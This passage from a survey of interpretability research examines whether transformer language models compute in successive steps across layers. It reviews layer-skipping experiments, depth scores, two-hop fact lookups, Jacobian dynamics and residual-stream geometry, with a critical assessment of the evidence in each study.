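$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

The effect of skipping a layer was measured as the largest change over all tokens and prompts, because some layers might matter only rarely. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half. So the layers in the second half seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

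In a second version, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. From about the middle on, the logit lens's predictions also came steadily closer to the model's final prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute results for later use.

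One of their own experiments gives some support to the idea that models compute in successive steps. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of another layer, without letting the change spread any further. This revealed strong direct connections between a few pairs of layers, which were sometimes far apart. Some of these connections also ran from one token to a later one, as they do in induction heads.

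The smaller Qwen 3 models showed a weaker version of the pattern in Llama. Qwen 3 32B used all its layers, but its early layers made little use of one another's results from previous tokens. It didn't start combining information across tokens until around layer 40 of 64, where a single layer did most of the combining. So not every model divides into two halves.

### Harder problems and more layers

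If a model solves problems in steps, questions with more steps should use deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at later token positions. A higher score means that the important layers lie deeper. They used 20 questions for each number of steps in MQuAKE, which contains questions that chain several facts together, and 20 for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of harder mathematical problems. The score rose with neither the number of steps nor the difficulty.

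This is evidence against a model that starts at the bottom and uses more layers for each further step, but it is weaker evidence against steps in general. Suppose a model uses layers 20 and 40 for a two-step question and layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 for a four-step question, and all these layers are equally important. The depth score falls from 30 to 25 even though the number of steps has doubled. The score also counts only effects at later positions, so it would largely miss a final step whose result goes straight to the output.

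Another experiment erased one token's information from a given layer onward, by replacing its residual stream with an average, to find how late in the network the rest of the model still uses that token. In a sum with several operations, a model that calculates from left to right should use the later numbers at later layers. But in Llama, all the numbers mattered about equally up to the middle of the network and very little after that. The model may process them in parallel, or it may collect all the numbers at the last token and calculate in steps there, which erasing the original tokens wouldn't reveal.

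Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, and these models did use deeper layers for later operations. The effect was stronger when training didn't require the models to predict the questions, and stronger still in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers several times. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem changed little. Transformers can therefore learn to use more depth for later steps, but ordinary pretraining may not encourage it. The researchers inspected only a few examples by hand, so this explanation is tentative.

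*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers effectively, but the share stayed about the same. It didn't increase on harder tasks or in versions trained to write long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that these versions reason better because they write more, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

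*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) provides some contrary evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned for a relational reasoning task. When the training didn't have to preserve general language ability, the models reached plausible answers at earlier layers on easier problems and used more layers to combine information. When the training was more restrictive, they showed only part of this pattern.

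Models may also use depth differently from token to token. In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) used the logit lens to find the layer at which each token's prediction settles in three open models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Depending on the model and subject, predictions for 63 to 94% of the tokens most informative about the correct answer settled only in about the last 15% of layers. But predictions for many other tokens also settle late, so these figures don't establish that informative tokens need more depth.

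Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models compute anything new. They trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 in the small model and layer 24 in the large one. The larger model seems to be a stretched-out version of the smaller one, but this result comes from only one pair of models.

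A stretched computation can still consist of steps. If the small model computed Texas at layer 7 and Austin at layer 14, and the large model computed them at layers 12 and 24, the maps would also match best at equal relative depth. The experiment is evidence that the extra layers don't add new kinds of steps, but it doesn't show that either model computes without successive steps. The extra layers appear useful. Among 132 models on a public leaderboard, depth predicted performance even after Csordás and colleagues accounted for width.

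### Two lookups in one pass

Two-hop questions require a model to find one fact and use it to look up another. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, and from him to Yoko Ono. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", because it might have guessed or memorised those answers.

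The researchers read the intermediate states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a second prompt and has the model describe it. The second prompt contains descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder. If the model writes about John Lennon when the state of "Imagine" replaces the placeholder's state, the state of "Imagine" probably contains the intermediate answer.

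The table gives the average layer at which each answer first appeared on questions the models answered correctly. An experiment on questions the models got wrong explains the last column.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer, at "Imagine" | Final answer, at "is" | Wrong answers fixable by back-patching at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
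| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

In all six models, the intermediate answer appeared before the final one. Biran and colleagues tested whether the model needed information from "Imagine" by blocking attention from the last token to that word over seven layers at a time. This test and two kinds of readout together showed relevant information moving to the last token in 78 to 97% of correctly answered cases, mostly in the middle layers.

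The order is good evidence for two steps, but how they connect is less clear. Patchscopes also decoded the intermediate answer at the last token in some cases. In three of the six models, it appeared there later, on average, than the final answer. The two averages cover different questions, so they don't prove that the order was reversed for any single question. Still, the intermediate answer, John Lennon, may not always be present at the last token in a recognisable form before the model reaches the final answer, Yoko Ono.

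A sequence of lookups can fail even if the model stores both facts. Suppose a model stores the names of spouses only in layers 5 to 12. If it doesn't identify John Lennon until layer 15, it can't go back to those layers to look up his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and reruns the layers in between. They used questions that the model got wrong even though it answered each half correctly on its own.

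For 32 to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and token, at least one back-patch produced the right answer. This fits the idea that the intermediate answer often comes too late. However, a question counted as fixed if any combination of source and target layer worked, and an 80-layer model has over 3,000 combinations, so some of the successes may be luck. Back-patching also gives the model more layers of processing, which could help even if the model had been refining an answer gradually. And although the intermediate answer appeared later on failed questions than on correct ones in four of the models, it appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

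### Longer chains of facts

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to questions with up to four steps, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On two-step questions, the order was the same as Biran and colleagues had found. On four-step questions, Llama's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first intermediate answer, which became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the final answer still became readable after the first intermediate answer, but at about the same depth as some of the later intermediate answers.

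A strict chain of lookups can't produce the final answer before the intermediate answers it depends on. Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers recall many facts related to the question at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant ones. The apparent sequence would then be the most common order of recall.

The study's interventions limit how much the early answers can explain. They replaced activations with those from a run with noise added to the subject, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, doing this in the shallow layers of the last few tokens had more effect than doing it at the subject. In Llama, where the reversed order was clearest, it had much less effect than at the subject. Llama may therefore hold an early guess at the last token without relying on it much. The study selected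 questions by whether the model answered all the parts correctly, which doesn't exclude memorised shortcuts that would make the final answer available early.

### Depth as time

Another way to study the whole stack is to treat each layer as one moment in time. The residual stream is then a point that moves from layer to layer, and researchers can borrow methods for studying systems that change over time. The effect of a small disturbance at one layer is given by that layer's Jacobian,

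$$J_l = \frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l}$$

which describes only the step to the next layer, whereas the Jacobian lens describes the average effect on the final one. A direction $v$ is an eigenvector of $J_l$ if the layer only rescales it, so that $J_l v = \lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. Three small matrices show what eigenvalues can reveal:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

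Matrix $A$ doubles a disturbance in one direction and halves it in the other, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5. Matrix $B$ turns every disturbance by 90 degrees, so no real vector keeps its direction, and the eigenvalues are the complex pair $i$ and $-i$. Both eigenvalues of $C$ are 0.5, but $C$ turns (0, 1) into (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long. Matrices like $C$, which lack a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, are called non-normal. They can amplify a disturbance even when all their eigenvalues are small.

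In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation at every depth. But a random real matrix of this size would have almost the same share, so the figure alone is weak evidence about what the models have learned.

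The change over depth is more informative. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how well the directions a layer amplifies most keep their orientation, on a scale where a symmetric matrix such as $A$ scores 1. In Llama, the score rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. When they subtracted the part of the Jacobian that passes the stream on unchanged, the score stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. Late layers therefore score high mainly because they leave more of the stream unchanged. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that layers in Llama's second half make smaller relative contributions.

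Multiplying the Jacobians of all layers shows how a disturbance at the bottom affects the final state. To count the directions that survive, Fernando and Guitchounts used the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total squared amplification. Two equally amplified directions give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. Over the whole of Llama, it was only 6.7, although the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo, it was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards. When they removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian in Llama but kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so the narrowing depends largely on that part.

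Weakly amplified directions can still carry information, but the effective rank gives them little weight. It is therefore not an upper limit on how many independent features can pass from the input to the output, although Fernando and Guitchounts treat it as one. In the example with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, both directions reach the output. The Jacobians also describe only small disturbances, and replacing one word with another can be a large one.

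They also found that the directions one layer amplifies most into its output hardly match those the next layer responds to most. This is evidence against a chain in which every layer passes its main result to the next, but not against a circuit that links distant layers or uses less prominent directions.

### The shape of the path

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) measures how sharply the path of the residual stream turns from one layer to the next. If one layer moves the state along (1, 0) and the next moves it along (1, 1), the turn is 45 degrees. In three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the average turn was 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that differed only in wording. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a more curved path indicates a more complex computation.

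This is weak evidence because the study used 150 short prompts and found only a correlation between curvature and the type of prompt. There is also a problem with one figure, which shows how far apart the meanings of ambiguous words move. Its caption refers to "mock data" and gives a ratio of 6.5, while the text gives 5.6.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) splits each layer's effect into two parts. The first is a simple transformation of each token's state by itself, estimated from similar states, and the second is the remainder. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the simple part pointed in almost the same direction as the whole change. When Yoo replaced a layer with the simple part alone, the output changed most where the remainder was largest, with an average rank correlation above 0.8 in four Pythia models.

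Yoo concludes that the important computation is concentrated in the unexplained part. Some of this correlation is expected, because a worse copy of a layer's output usually disturbs the later layers more. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about measures of overall size or direction, because a small part of a layer's change can strongly affect the output.

None of these measures shows what a layer computes. Path length and curvature depend only on distances and angles, so a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin could have the same shape as one from Oakland through California to Sacramento. Whether the path turns sharply at layer 10 or stays smooth, its shape doesn't show whether the model represented Texas along the way.

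Such measures are also unreliable for deciding which layers matter. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, compared three of them on 31 models and used them to choose which layers to remove. When they removed 15% or 20% of the layers, only the measure that compares how each layer and the final layer group a set of texts did better than random choice. The measure based on the speed and curvature of the path helped only when they removed the fewest layers.

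### Two compatible pictures

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two kinds of study measure different things. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 10 to the stream, and the part that depends on Texas has length 1. Removing Texas then changes the layer's contribution by about 10%. That looks minor next to the effects of other layers, but it may determine whether the model says "Austin". Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over tokens and prompts, so their results can include rare events, but each value still combines all the features a layer writes.

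The two-hop results even fit their division of Llama into two halves. In all six models in the table, the final answer first appeared before or almost exactly at the middle of the network. In Llama 3 70B, it appeared around layer 31 of 80, while attention and MLP outputs did not favour the predicted word until around layers 56 and 68. So the lookups could happen mostly in the first half, and the second half could turn their result into a prediction.

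Traced circuits can also make a model's computation look tidier than it is. Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases from the successful ones, and Gemma 2 2B had direct paths from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. Finding a two-step path on one prompt doesn't show how often the model uses two steps on similar questions, or how much it relies on a direct path when both are available.

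The main disagreement is about whether models take more steps when a problem requires them. The evidence for two steps is fairly strong, but neither the depth scores nor the four-step questions show that models generally add steps as needed. A model could do a few steps within a fixed range of layers and rely on parallel recall or memorised associations for the rest. This would explain both the Dallas circuit and a depth score that doesn't rise.

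It is less clear whether newer models divide into halves this way. Qwen 3 32B differs from Llama, and the J-lens detected unstated concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to about 92% of the way through the model. OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, the newest models in the whole-layer studies here, are much smaller. Fernando and Guitchounts measured how disturbances spread through them, but not whether the models use more layers for harder questions.
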